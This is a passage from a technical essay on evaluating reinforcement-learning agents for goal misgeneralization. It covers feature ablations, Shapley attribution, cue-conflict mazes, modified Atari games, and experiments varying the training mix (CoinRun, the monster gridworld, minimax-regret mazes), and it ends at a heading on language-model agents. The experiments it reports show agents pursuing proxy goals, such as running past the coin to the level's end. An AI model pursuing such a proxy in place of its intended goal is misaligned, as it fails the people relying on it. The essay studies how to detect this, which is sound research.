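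Their experiments also help separate recognizing the situation from acting well in it. They trained agents in 20 versions of each task. In some tasks, one policy could do well in every version, but in others, such as those with inverted motors, no single policy without memory could. A policy with neither memory nor information about the version scored 0.71 out of 1 on the first group and 0.41 on the second. Adding information about the version raised the second score to 0.74, and an agent with memory scored 0.73 without that information. Most of the drop between the groups therefore came from not having identified the version. The memory agent also had a much larger network, which may have helped. The inverted-motor tests used only motors that ran fully forwards or fully backwards, so the low score there reflects a policy that compromised between these two endpoints, not a dip in performance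 at settings between them.

The environment may also cause the dip. On the path from normal to inverted motors, the motors do nothing at α = 0.5, so an agent trained at both ends would have a deep dip there, and every other agent would fail there too. If a reference score dips at the same place, the agent may not be the cause.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained policies with three camera positions and tested them on a real robot at new ones. An ordinary policy succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts with the camera between two of the trained positions, and in 11 of 30 with it between another pair. It succeeded in 20 of 30 at a new position farther away than the trained one that position was based on, so being between two trained positions gave no clear advantage. A second policy, trained to act consistently across the three views, succeeded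 in 23 of 30 and 20 of 30 attempts at the same two in-between positions, which shows that the ordinary policy's 11 successes were well below what was possible from that view. With 30 attempts each, the difference between 11 and 20 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference between 17 and 20 is not.

### A rise

If performance improves along the path, the most likely reason is that B is easier, perhaps because the workshop has wider gaps between its benches. The reference score would then rise too, and the normalised score might stay level or fall.

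A change in the environment can also raise an agent's success rate by undoing its mistakes. Suppose the robot gets stuck against a table leg in half of its kitchen episodes and keeps driving forward, but any wheel slip would free it. If it slips with probability α at each step and has 100 steps left, it escapes with probability 1 − (1 − α)¹⁰⁰. At α = 0.01, that is 63%, so overall success rises from 50% to about 82%, assuming slipping does no other harm. The policy's action in each state has not changed, and a good planner would have succeeded every time in both environments. A rise in success with 100% agreement and a flat reference score would therefore point to this explanation.

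Small rises are often noise. In the dim-light experiment, one policy's success rate rose by 10 percentage points with the lights off, but that was only one extra success in ten attempts, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −28 to +45 points.

Some evidence compares different agents and can be mistaken for a rising curve. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) created 60 versions of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. In many of them, they added random noise to the table of probabilities that governs what happens next, then rescaled each row to add up to 1. They trained some agents in the noisy game and others in the game without noise, then tested both in the noisy game. In several versions, the agents trained without noise did better, although we would expect agents trained in the test environment to have the advantage. Each result was an average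 over 500 agents.

Both groups still scored lower when there was more noise, so neither had a rising degradation curve. The surprising result was the gap between them at the same noise level, which seems to depend on what the agents tried during training. The agents trained without noise did as well or better when both groups had tried nearly the same actions in the same states, but the agents trained with noise tended to score higher when the groups' experience differed more. The correlations were modest, with absolute values of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. The main experiments used agents that store a separate value for every state and action, and Bono and colleagues leave open whether the conclusions extend to neural networks.

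A specialist trained at a given path position is not necessarily the best agent there. When other trained agents are available, it is safer to test several at each position, then run the highest scorer on fresh episodes and use that new score as the reference, since its first score may have been partly luck.

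## Finding which feature accounts for the change

Suppose the cup-fetching robot succeeds in 95% of episodes in the kitchen and 30% in the workshop, and the path between them changes the floor texture and the furniture layout at the same rate. A sharp drop in success at α = 0.4 could then come from either feature, and running more episodes would not show which.

### Changing and restoring single features

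The simplest remedy is to start in A and move one feature towards B, keeping everything else the same. Suppose success is 0.95 in the kitchen, 0.90 with only the workshop's floor texture (its appearance, not its grip), 0.85 with only the workshop's layout, and 0.30 with both. Changing the texture alone lowers success by 0.05 and changing the layout alone lowers it by 0.10, so the single changes account for 0.15 of the 0.65 fall seen when both change.

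The evaluator should then start in B and restore one feature at a time. Restoring the kitchen's texture in the workshop leaves only the layout different, and success rises from 0.30 to 0.85. Restoring the layout instead raises it to 0.90. These gains of 0.55 and 0.60 add up to 1.15, which is more than the robot lost between A and B. Both sums are correct because changing a feature in A measures its effect while everything else is familiar, whereas restoring it in B measures its effect once everything else has changed.

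A likely explanation is that the robot can find its way by either feature and gets lost only when both are missing. An evaluator who tested only environments that differed from A in one feature would have concluded that neither feature mattered much.

If both features can change gradually, each comparison can be plotted as a curve. The environments then form a square with the four rooms above at its corners. Testing every combination of 11 textures and 11 layouts takes 121 environments, but testing only the four sides of the square takes 40. In this example, the curve for texture is nearly flat in the kitchen's layout but falls by 0.55 in the workshop's. The curve for the workshop's layout also shows how much the texture must change before the robot fails.

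### Dividing the fall between features

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the fall among the features by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could change. Changing the texture causes a fall of 0.05 before the layout changes and 0.55 after, so the texture's share is 0.30. Changing the layout causes a fall of 0.10 before the texture changes and 0.60 after, so the layout's share is 0.35. The two shares add up to the total fall of 0.65.

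Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, used this method to explain why a predictive model performs differently in two environments. For K features, let v(S) be the fall in performance when only the features in the set S have changed. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(K − |S| − 1)!/K!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

This average hides how the features interact. The interaction is

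J(neither changed) − J(texture changed) − J(layout changed) + J(both changed),

which is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.85 + 0.30 = −0.50 here. So 0.50 of the loss appears only when both features change, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Other robots could have the same shares for quite different reasons:

| Robot | Texture changed | Layout changed | Both changed | Interaction | Share of texture | Share of layout |
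|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Each feature matters separately | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Both features are necessary | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

If the owner repainted the workshop floor to look like the kitchen's, success would rise by 0.55 for the robot that needs only one feature, by 0.30 for the robot with separate losses, and not at all for the robot that needs both. The Shapley value is the same for all three, so test reports should include the results used to calculate it.

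Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a single success rate, because the interaction is calculated from four success rates and each one adds error. With 100 independent episodes in each room, the 95% interval for the interaction of −0.50 would be about ±0.14. That is precise enough here, but narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 730 episodes per room.

With two values per feature, K features have 2ᴷ combinations: 128 for seven features, 4,096 for twelve and over a million for twenty. The number of orders in which the features can be changed grows even faster, as with the routes between *HERD*'s robots. Zhang and colleagues compute exact shares only when there are few candidates, and otherwise approximate them. One option is to sample orders at random, which for 20 orders of ten features takes at most 182 environments instead of 1,024. Testing every pair of changes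 takes only 57, including the endpoints and single changes, but would miss a failure that requires three changes at once.

The shares also depend on what the evaluator counts as a feature. Suppose dimmer lamps make the robot's camera use a longer exposure, which blurs the image. If the evaluator lists light and blur separately, some of the lost performance may be attributed to the blur, although only the lamps changed. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by dividing the loss among the mechanisms that generate the data, which requires knowing the causal structure. They show that two different structures can produce exactly the same change in performance, so the evaluator cannot infer the structure from the scores alone. In a simulator, the evaluator could also blur the image while keeping the lamps bright, to learn how much of the light's effect comes through the blur.

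### How often features interact

If interactions between features were rare, evaluators could usually change one feature at a time. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) found evidence that they are rare in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. In simulation, they tested all 21 pairs of seven features, including lighting, table texture and camera position. For 16 pairs, success with both features changed was within 6% of success with only the more harmful one changed. By the same measure, the robot's success in the worked example is 65% lower with both features changed.

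Their real robot behaved similarly. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts normally and 52.8% with a new table texture. Adding a new background gave 55.6%, and adding unfamiliar objects gave 50.0%. Xie and colleagues conclude that researchers can study such features individually.

*LIBERO-Plus* reports the opposite for OpenVLA-OFT, after 2,000 trials of each single change and each pair. Let s₀₀ be success with neither feature changed, s₁₀ and s₀₁ success with one changed, and s₁₁ success with both. The benchmark's measure of interaction has the same sign as

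s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁.

The interaction between two changes is negative when making both leaves a smaller proportion of the agent's original success rate than the product of the proportions left by each change alone. It was consistently negative in the tested pairs.

The different measures don't explain this conflict. For most of Xie and colleagues' pairs, success with both features changed was about the same as success with only the more harmful one changed, and the *LIBERO-Plus* measure is normally positive in such cases. Differences in training may explain it better. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in several versions of each environment, and their real-robot pairs used the features that varied most in the training data. In any case, an evaluator can't assume that features act separately and should at least test B with each feature restored.

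### The grass-and-sand maze

Changing a feature shows only whether performance depends on it, while a cue conflict can also show what the agent does instead. Déletang and colleagues built a simple cue conflict in a T-shaped maze, with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar and a floor of either grass or sand. They trained agent A in mazes where the floor always matched the pill's side, and agent B in all four combinations of floor and side. Both agents succeeded almost every time in agent A's training mazes.

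The researchers next changed the pill's side independently of the floor, and the floor independently of the pill. They estimated these probabilities from 1,000 runs:

| Condition | Choice measured | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, floor matching | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, floor matching | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Pill placed on the left, floor independent | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
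| Pill placed on the right, floor independent | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to grass, pill independent | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Floor set to sand, pill independent | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent A went almost entirely by the floor. It reached the pill about half the time because the floor pointed to the correct side in about half the mazes. Agent B went to the pill on either floor, so the mazes with a mismatched floor were solvable. (The paper's text pairs sand with the left in training, while its table implies that grass went with the left. One label must be wrong, but the conclusion does not depend on it.)

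Déletang and colleagues point out that moving the pill shows that something is wrong, but finding the feature the agent follows instead can be much harder. They had only one obvious candidate. An agent may also use something that is not on a list of the environment's features, such as its own position.

They tested for this in another T-maze, where the floor at the start indicated the correct side and the agent could see only the adjacent squares. An agent with no internal memory still chose correctly about 98% of the time. The researchers suspected that it kept track of the answer by walking along one wall or the other, so they pushed it to the opposite wall partway through. Its success rate fell to 11% with one floor type and 0.4% with the other. An agent with internal memory still chose correctly 99.6% of the time after the same push.

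### Finding where the choice flips

In the grass-and-sand maze, both cues were at full strength. An evaluator can also vary their strengths to estimate how much each one influences the agent. Suppose the floor signals left and the pill is on the right. At α = 0 the floor's pattern is clear and the pill is invisible. As α rises, the floor fades to plain grey and the pill becomes visible. If each cue's pull is proportional to its strength, a simple model is

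P(left) = σ(w₁(1 − α) − w₂α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here w₁ is the pull of the full-strength floor and w₂ that of the fully visible pill. The agent is equally likely to go either way when the pulls are equal, w₁(1 − α) = w₂α, which gives the flip point

α* = w₁/(w₁ + w₂).

If w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 2, the flip comes at α* = 0.75. The ratio of the two pulls is α*/(1 − α*) = 3, so the full-strength floor pulls the agent three times as hard as the fully visible pill. The flip point doesn't show how strong either pull is. With w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.2, the flip would also come at 0.75, but the agent would go left only 65% of the time even at α = 0. The two agents differ in the curve's slope at the flip point, which is −(w₁ + w₂)/4.

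The model assumes that the pulls add together and that the agent has no preference for one side. A side preference b changes the flip point to (w₁ + b)/(w₁ + w₂). To correct for this, the evaluator can run a mirrored version, with the floor signalling right and the pill on the left, and average the two flip points.

A second path can check whether the pulls add up. Suppose the pill stays fully visible while the floor fades. The model predicts a flip when the floor is at one third of its full strength, since 6 × ⅓ = 2. But the agent might instead always go to a pill it can see, and be unable to detect one that is less than 75% visible. That agent would also flip at 0.75 on the original path, but on the second path it would go to the pill from the start. If we tested only the original path, we could mistake a failure to detect the pill for a strong reliance on the floor.

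A well-known example of testing which feature determines behaviour comes from image recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes tests on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. Standard image classifiers usually named the object that matched the texture, whereas people usually named the one that matched the shape.

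Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, noticed that the texture filled the whole image while the shape took up only part of it. They kept one classifier unchanged and altered only the test images. On the original images, the classifier chose the shape in 21% of the cases where it named either the shape's object or the texture's. Masking the background raised this to 66%, and other alterations that included shrinking the object raised it to 89%. The 89% figure is less convincing because the classifier named either object in only 43% of those images, compared with 66% of the originals. Masking alone did not cause this drop. A statement such as "this agent relies more on texture" therefore needs a description of how strong each cue was, and it is safer to compare two agents on the same path.

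*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that a cue conflict shows which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes weakening texture, shape or colour separately and measuring the loss of accuracy. It concludes that the classifiers depend on local details of shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two methods can give different results for a robot that can use either feature, because one feature may clearly dominate in a conflict even though removing it does little harm to performance.

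### Colour and shape preferences in trained agents

Brown and Young ran a much larger cue-conflict experiment than the one in the grass-and-sand maze. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one kind of object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of objects from a set of 24 (six shapes in four colours), with 100 mazes per pair. Many of these environments had colours or shapes that the agent had never seen.

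The object scores that predicted about 90% of the agents' choices come from a model like the one above, with the S-shaped function σ applied to the difference between two objects' scores. The 90% figure excludes near-ties, where an agent's two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

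The experiment also tests whether the influences of two features add up. Brown and Young measured how far each model's predictions were from the observed choices, so lower scores are better. Guessing scored 0.368. Giving each agent one value per colour and one per shape, and adding them, scored 0.125. Giving it a separate value for every object scored 0.092. Addition achieved about 88% of the improvement over guessing that separate values did. Some of the remaining gap may come from the separate-value model having more than twice as many adjustable numbers. Addition looks like a reasonable first approximation in these mazes, though agents elsewhere may combine features differently.

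Features from earlier training can also affect behaviour. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An evaluator who knew only about the later stage might never think to test blue.

Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random seed. The seed can matter a great deal, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of more than 1,000 agents. They started from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent usually went to the gem, but this may not show a preference for colour over shape, because the gem was visible more often. Shrinking the game's images for the agent made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems only about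 a fifth of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But many preferred a green line to the gem, which looked like a preference for shape.

The explanation seems to be how images represent colour. A yellow object is bright in both the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that uses the green channel can see a green line but not a red one. The researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and those that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship explained 56% of the variation between agents. The researchers had chosen the categories "colour" and "shape", but many agents had learned something closer to "bright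 in the green channel". A path that varies only the features people have names for could miss such a feature.

In one of the study's tests, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time because the object was in the way, so the researchers treated an 80% preference as a full one. They also recorded how long episodes took. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps and random ones in about 96, so a long episode suggested that the agent had lost competence, not just changed its goal.

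### Modified Atari games

Unlike mazes made for an experiment, which contain cues that the researchers chose, ordinary video games can contain cues that nobody intended. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent could therefore play well by watching the opponent.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, tested this by making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. They couldn't edit the game's code, so they overwrote the part of its memory that stores the paddle's position. The ball itself was unaffected. They made similar changes to other games and compared agents trained on the original, agents trained on the modified version, and a few human players:

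| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, modified game | Agent trained on the modified game | People, original and modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 and −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 and 6,149 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 and 29.3 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 and 12,200 |

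The Pong result is good evidence that the agent relied on the opponent's movement. Agents trained on the modified game scored 18.1, so the change did not make winning harder. Maps of the important parts of the image would not have revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that plays properly.

The Kangaroo result is weaker evidence, although the fall to zero looks more dramatic, because agents trained without enemies also scored 0. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the original agents had never reached the end of the level, so they had not learned that reaching it earns a reward. The modified game may simply have removed the points they knew how to earn.

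In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the work to more than 200 modifications, most designed to make games easier. They argue that this answers the objection about difficulty, because an agent that understood the game should do at least as well when it gets easier. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 modified games they played. IMPALA, which coped better than the other standard methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of those 15.

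The researchers had chosen modifications on which most agents did worse, so the figure of 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail. On a broader set of modifications covering 17 games, every type of agent still performed worse, although IMPALA's average remained above expert human level. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped well with colour changes but still failed on most changes to gameplay.

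Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores alone aren't enough to show this, because an easier game can still be unfamiliar. For instance, an agent that has only seen moving cars may play badly when they stop, even if it never used their movement as a shortcut.

### Telling reliance from unfamiliarity

The same objection applies to every intermediate environment. If the robot fails on a floor halfway between tile and concrete, it may have relied on the tile pattern to find the cup, or the strange floor may have disrupted a network that would otherwise have ignored it. The floor causes the failure in both cases, but only in the first did the robot use it to find the cup.

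A useful control is to make an equally unfamiliar change to something that gave no information about the cup in training, such as the pattern on a wall. Suppose the half-changed floor lowers the robot's success rate from 95% to 60%. If the strange wall also lowers it to about 60%, unfamiliarity is enough to explain the drop. If the robot still succeeds in 93% of episodes with the strange wall, its behaviour probably depends on the floor itself. But it is hard to make two changes equally unfamiliar. The floor fills more of the camera image than the wall, so the evaluator should at least match how many pixels change and how much they change.

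*LIBERO-Plus* contains a rough version of this control. For five of the robot policies tested, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene lowered success only slightly, but moving the target object lowered it a lot. The policies could evidently tolerate some novelty, which supports the paper's conclusion that they had partly memorized where the target would be. The comparison is imperfect because moving the target also changes the movements the robot has to make.

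Another control presents familiar values in new combinations. In the grass-and-sand maze, agent A had seen both floors and both pill positions many times, but never in mismatched pairs. When they were mismatched, it walked to the end that the floor indicated, even though the pill was at the other end. A confused agent might have stopped, wandered or chosen at random. Systematic errors in the direction the evaluator predicted are much stronger evidence that an agent relies on a feature than a low score is.

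The Pong experiment could use the same test. The opponent's paddle could stop where it would be in the original game if the ball were near the top of the screen, while the actual ball travelled towards the bottom. If the agent's paddle moved to the top, that would show it was following the opponent. If it moved erratically, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

Agents trained on the modified environment, like agent B or the retrained Pong agents, can't settle this question by themselves. They show that the environment is solvable, but they differ from the original agent in how familiar they are with it as well as in what they rely on. A closer comparison is an agent trained on half-changed floors that still indicate where the cup is. If it does well on those floors but goes to the wrong place when the floor indicates a location other than the cup's, the floor's unfamiliar appearance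 can't explain the error.

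## Changing the training mixture instead of the test environment

A second kind of experiment keeps the test fixed and changes the training. For the cup-fetching robot, the cup might be by the window in nearly all training episodes and elsewhere in a small share q of them. The engineers train separate robots with q = 0, 1%, 5% and so on, then test them all with the cup away from the window.

An environment is distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy there can earn clearly less than one that pursues the intended goal. The experiment measures

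H(q) = the expected return, in one fixed test, of an agent trained with a share q of distinguishing environments.

J(α) describes one policy across many environments, while H(q) describes one training method across many training mixtures. If H(q) jumps between q = 1% and q = 5%, the method needs an amount of distinguishing evidence somewhere in that range. We can't tell from the jump what any particular trained robot relies on. H(q) can be nonlinear, whereas mixing test episodes gives a straight line.

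### Why rare evidence may not be enough

Suppose a robot always drives to the window, so it fails in every distinguishing episode, while a better robot would succeed in 95% of them. If these episodes make up 1% of training (q = 1%), the first robot's average success rate in training is only 0.95 percentage points lower, and training may not be precise enough to correct such a small difference.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this as a theorem. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the non-distinguishing environments and at most 1 in the others, which make up a fraction q of training. Its average training return is therefore within q of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and q is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. The theorem does not establish how likely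 that is.

At q = 0, more precise training does not help either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training setting but diverge substantially elsewhere, a capable agent that is optimal in training may still pursue the wrong one. An agent that passes the test at q = 0 therefore does so because of the training method's biases or by chance.

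### The coin in CoinRun

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward is a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character gets the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle or has taken 1,000 steps.

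Since the coin is always at the end, an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to get the coin or to go right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level. They generally ignored the coin, though they sometimes ran into it by accident. The researchers first called this an "objective robustness failure", then adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" in the 2022 version of their paper.

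To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Its network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy but does not choose actions. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had evidently learned different proxies.

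The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. The 2021 version lists shares of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%, and the chart in the 2022 version extends to 20%. Both versions give the failure rates only in charts. In the 2021 chart, agents trained with a 2% share missed the coin and ran to the end about a third as often as agents trained with a 0% share. Larger shares generally reduced the failure rate further.

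Even 2% may overstate how much evidence the agents needed, because an agent that runs right often hits a randomly placed coin anyway. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. If the 2022 agents' training levels were similar, at most 0.8% of those training levels (41% of the 2% with random coins) would have penalized an agent for running right.

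The experiment also needs a baseline, because a program that moved right with random jumps got the coin in 55.50% of levels, nearly as often as the standard agent (59.13%). Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and they saw it jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it. An agent retrained with their own method, which used one piece of human feedback about the goal, reached 71.70%, so the standard agent was well below what was possible.

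Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than that, even at a share of 0%. The coin may have attracted them slightly, but the chart isn't enough to tell. It shows goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins, but competence failure (dying or getting stuck) on levels where the coin is usually at the end. Readers therefore can't add the two rates to find how often the agents got the coin, or tell how often they died in the test levels.

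### Longer episodes in the monster gridworld

An evaluator can also vary how much distinguishing evidence each episode contains. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, did this with a 14-by-14 grid containing five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earned 1 point. Colliding with a monster cost 1 point unless the agent had a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while any monsters remain, then collect apples.

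The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes rarely saw a grid without them. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random, as we would expect if they were no longer seeking shields.

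The 25-step agents were rewarded for apples and never for shields, so their training contained the information needed to learn the right goal. The agents also created the unfamiliar situation themselves by destroying the monsters. Shah and colleagues tested no length between 25 and 100 steps, so the results only roughly locate the length at which training succeeds. They trained ten agents for each length and discarded the best and worst, so the results also provide little information about unusual agents.

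### Mazes with rare distinguishing examples

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers much smaller shares. It draws each training maze from

(1 − q) × ordinary mazes + q × distinguishing mazes,

with q from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0 and 100% for comparison. (The paper calls this share α, which here means path position.) The test uses 256 distinguishing mazes from three environments. The last column gives the approximate share at which the standard training method, domain randomization, begins to succeed:

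| Environment | Ordinary mazes | Distinguishing mazes | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third environment, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The proxy is to collect keys for their own sake, which works well when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

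Domain randomization draws new mazes from the mixture throughout training. The other methods look for mazes with high regret, where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so they train on those mazes more often. One, PLR⊥, stores 4,096 high-regret mazes and trains on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored mazes. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls but not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

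In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, every regret-based method succeeded at a share of 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL did best when a graph algorithm supplied the exact best return for each maze. It then largely succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. By my count from the published settings, domain randomization draws about 1.6 million mazes in a standard run, so a share of 0.001% is about 16 mazes.

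ACCEL could store and copy these rare distinguishing mazes, so the agent saw far more of them than you would expect from the share. For regret-based methods, q measures how often these mazes are available, not how often the agent trains on them.

Without the exact best return, the methods estimated it from the highest return achieved in any attempt at the maze. This worked badly with keys and chests because an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance when chests are rare. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomization.

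The paper also proves that minimizing the worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralization. If policies can observe the whole maze, at least one has zero regret in every maze. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore loses at most ε in any test drawn from those mazes. The proof assumes an adversary that can choose any maze, whereas the adversaries in the main experiments could use only mazes they had drawn or edited. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even at q = 0, but only because the edits added the kind of maze that the original training mixture lacked.

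### Ruling out competence failure

A low score in the distinguishing mazes could also mean that the mouse could not navigate, so the researchers checked each agent's return in ordinary mazes and its proxy return in distinguishing ones. Agents trained at nearly every share did well in ordinary mazes. Where agents trained with domain randomization earned little for reaching the cheese, they earned a high proxy return for reaching the corner or the dish, so they could still navigate.

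The opposite pattern is less informative. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so an agent that goes straight there usually never visits the corner. Its proxy return would fall even if the corner still attracted it somewhat.

The check is also weaker for keys and chests, where the proxy is hard to define. The researchers used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. At most three chests are available in the distinguishing mazes, so carrying more than three keys suggests excessive collecting. Agents trained at q = 100% had never seen mazes with few keys and many chests, and they did worse in them, so an evaluator should keep testing ordinary mazes as q rises.

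### What a threshold depends on

The share of distinguishing examples an agent needs depends partly on its input, so the 1% and 10% figures from these experiments can't be assumed to hold for agents in general. In the cheese-on-a-dish mazes, the researchers deliberately favoured the proxy by including six copies of the dish's position in the agent's input and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, domain randomization was fairly successful even at small shares.

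Training length also matters. At a share of 0.1% in the same mazes, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the best possible return. At lower shares, however, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

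Each point on the curve also comes from different agents, so chance differences between training runs can look like effects of the mixture. Suppose that at q = 1%, four of eight agents succeed in 90% of test episodes and the other four in 10%. Their average is 50%, with a standard error of about 15 points, although no agent has a success rate near 50%. Plotting each agent separately would show the two groups.

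*Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization*, a summary of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's study, reports that some unusual learned goals appeared in only about one in 500 agents. In an experiment with eight agents for each share of the training mixture, the eight agents at any given share would miss such a goal 98% of the time.

### Running every agent along the same path

The two experiments can be combined by testing each retrained agent at every path position. Let H(q, α) be the expected return in M(α) of an agent trained with share q. Suppose the path moves the cup from the window at α = 0 to the far end of the room at α = 1, and the success rates, in percent, are as follows (the figures are invented):

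| Share q in training | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 95 | 92 | 55 | 15 | 8 |
| 5% | 95 | 94 | 93 | 70 | 35 |
| 20% | 95 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 92 |

There is one agent per share, so each row is a frozen agent's degradation curve, and each column shows how the training mixture affects success on one test. A 1% share raised success from 10% to 55% halfway along the path but made little difference in the last column, so an evaluator who looked only at that column would miss the improvement.

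*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes an experiment much like this. The researchers tested one agent from each combination of method and share in 122 versions of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with larger shares or more advanced methods generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some still failed when it was on certain squares. An average over random mazes would hide these failures. Because the researchers tested only one agent per combination, it is unclear whether another training run would produce the same ones.

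Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of a CoinRun level, in both training and testing, instead of varying how often it moved. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level also succeeded when it could be anywhere in the level. But each wider test range included the positions near the end, so its average combined easy and hard cases. Testing one coin position at a time would show more clearly where an agent fails.

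Varying the goal's position slightly during training does not always stop an agent from relying on a proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed at random within a region around one corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent can learn that the cheese moves around near the corner without learning to look for it elsewhere, so the test path should extend well beyond the positions used in training.

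Training takes most of the compute in a combined experiment. Each of the original CoinRun agents took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, so training ten agents at each of five shares would take about 1,500 hours. Running the trained agents at more path positions takes much less compute, and an evaluator who saves them all can also test them on a new path when someone suspects a different proxy.

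## Applying the method to language-model agents

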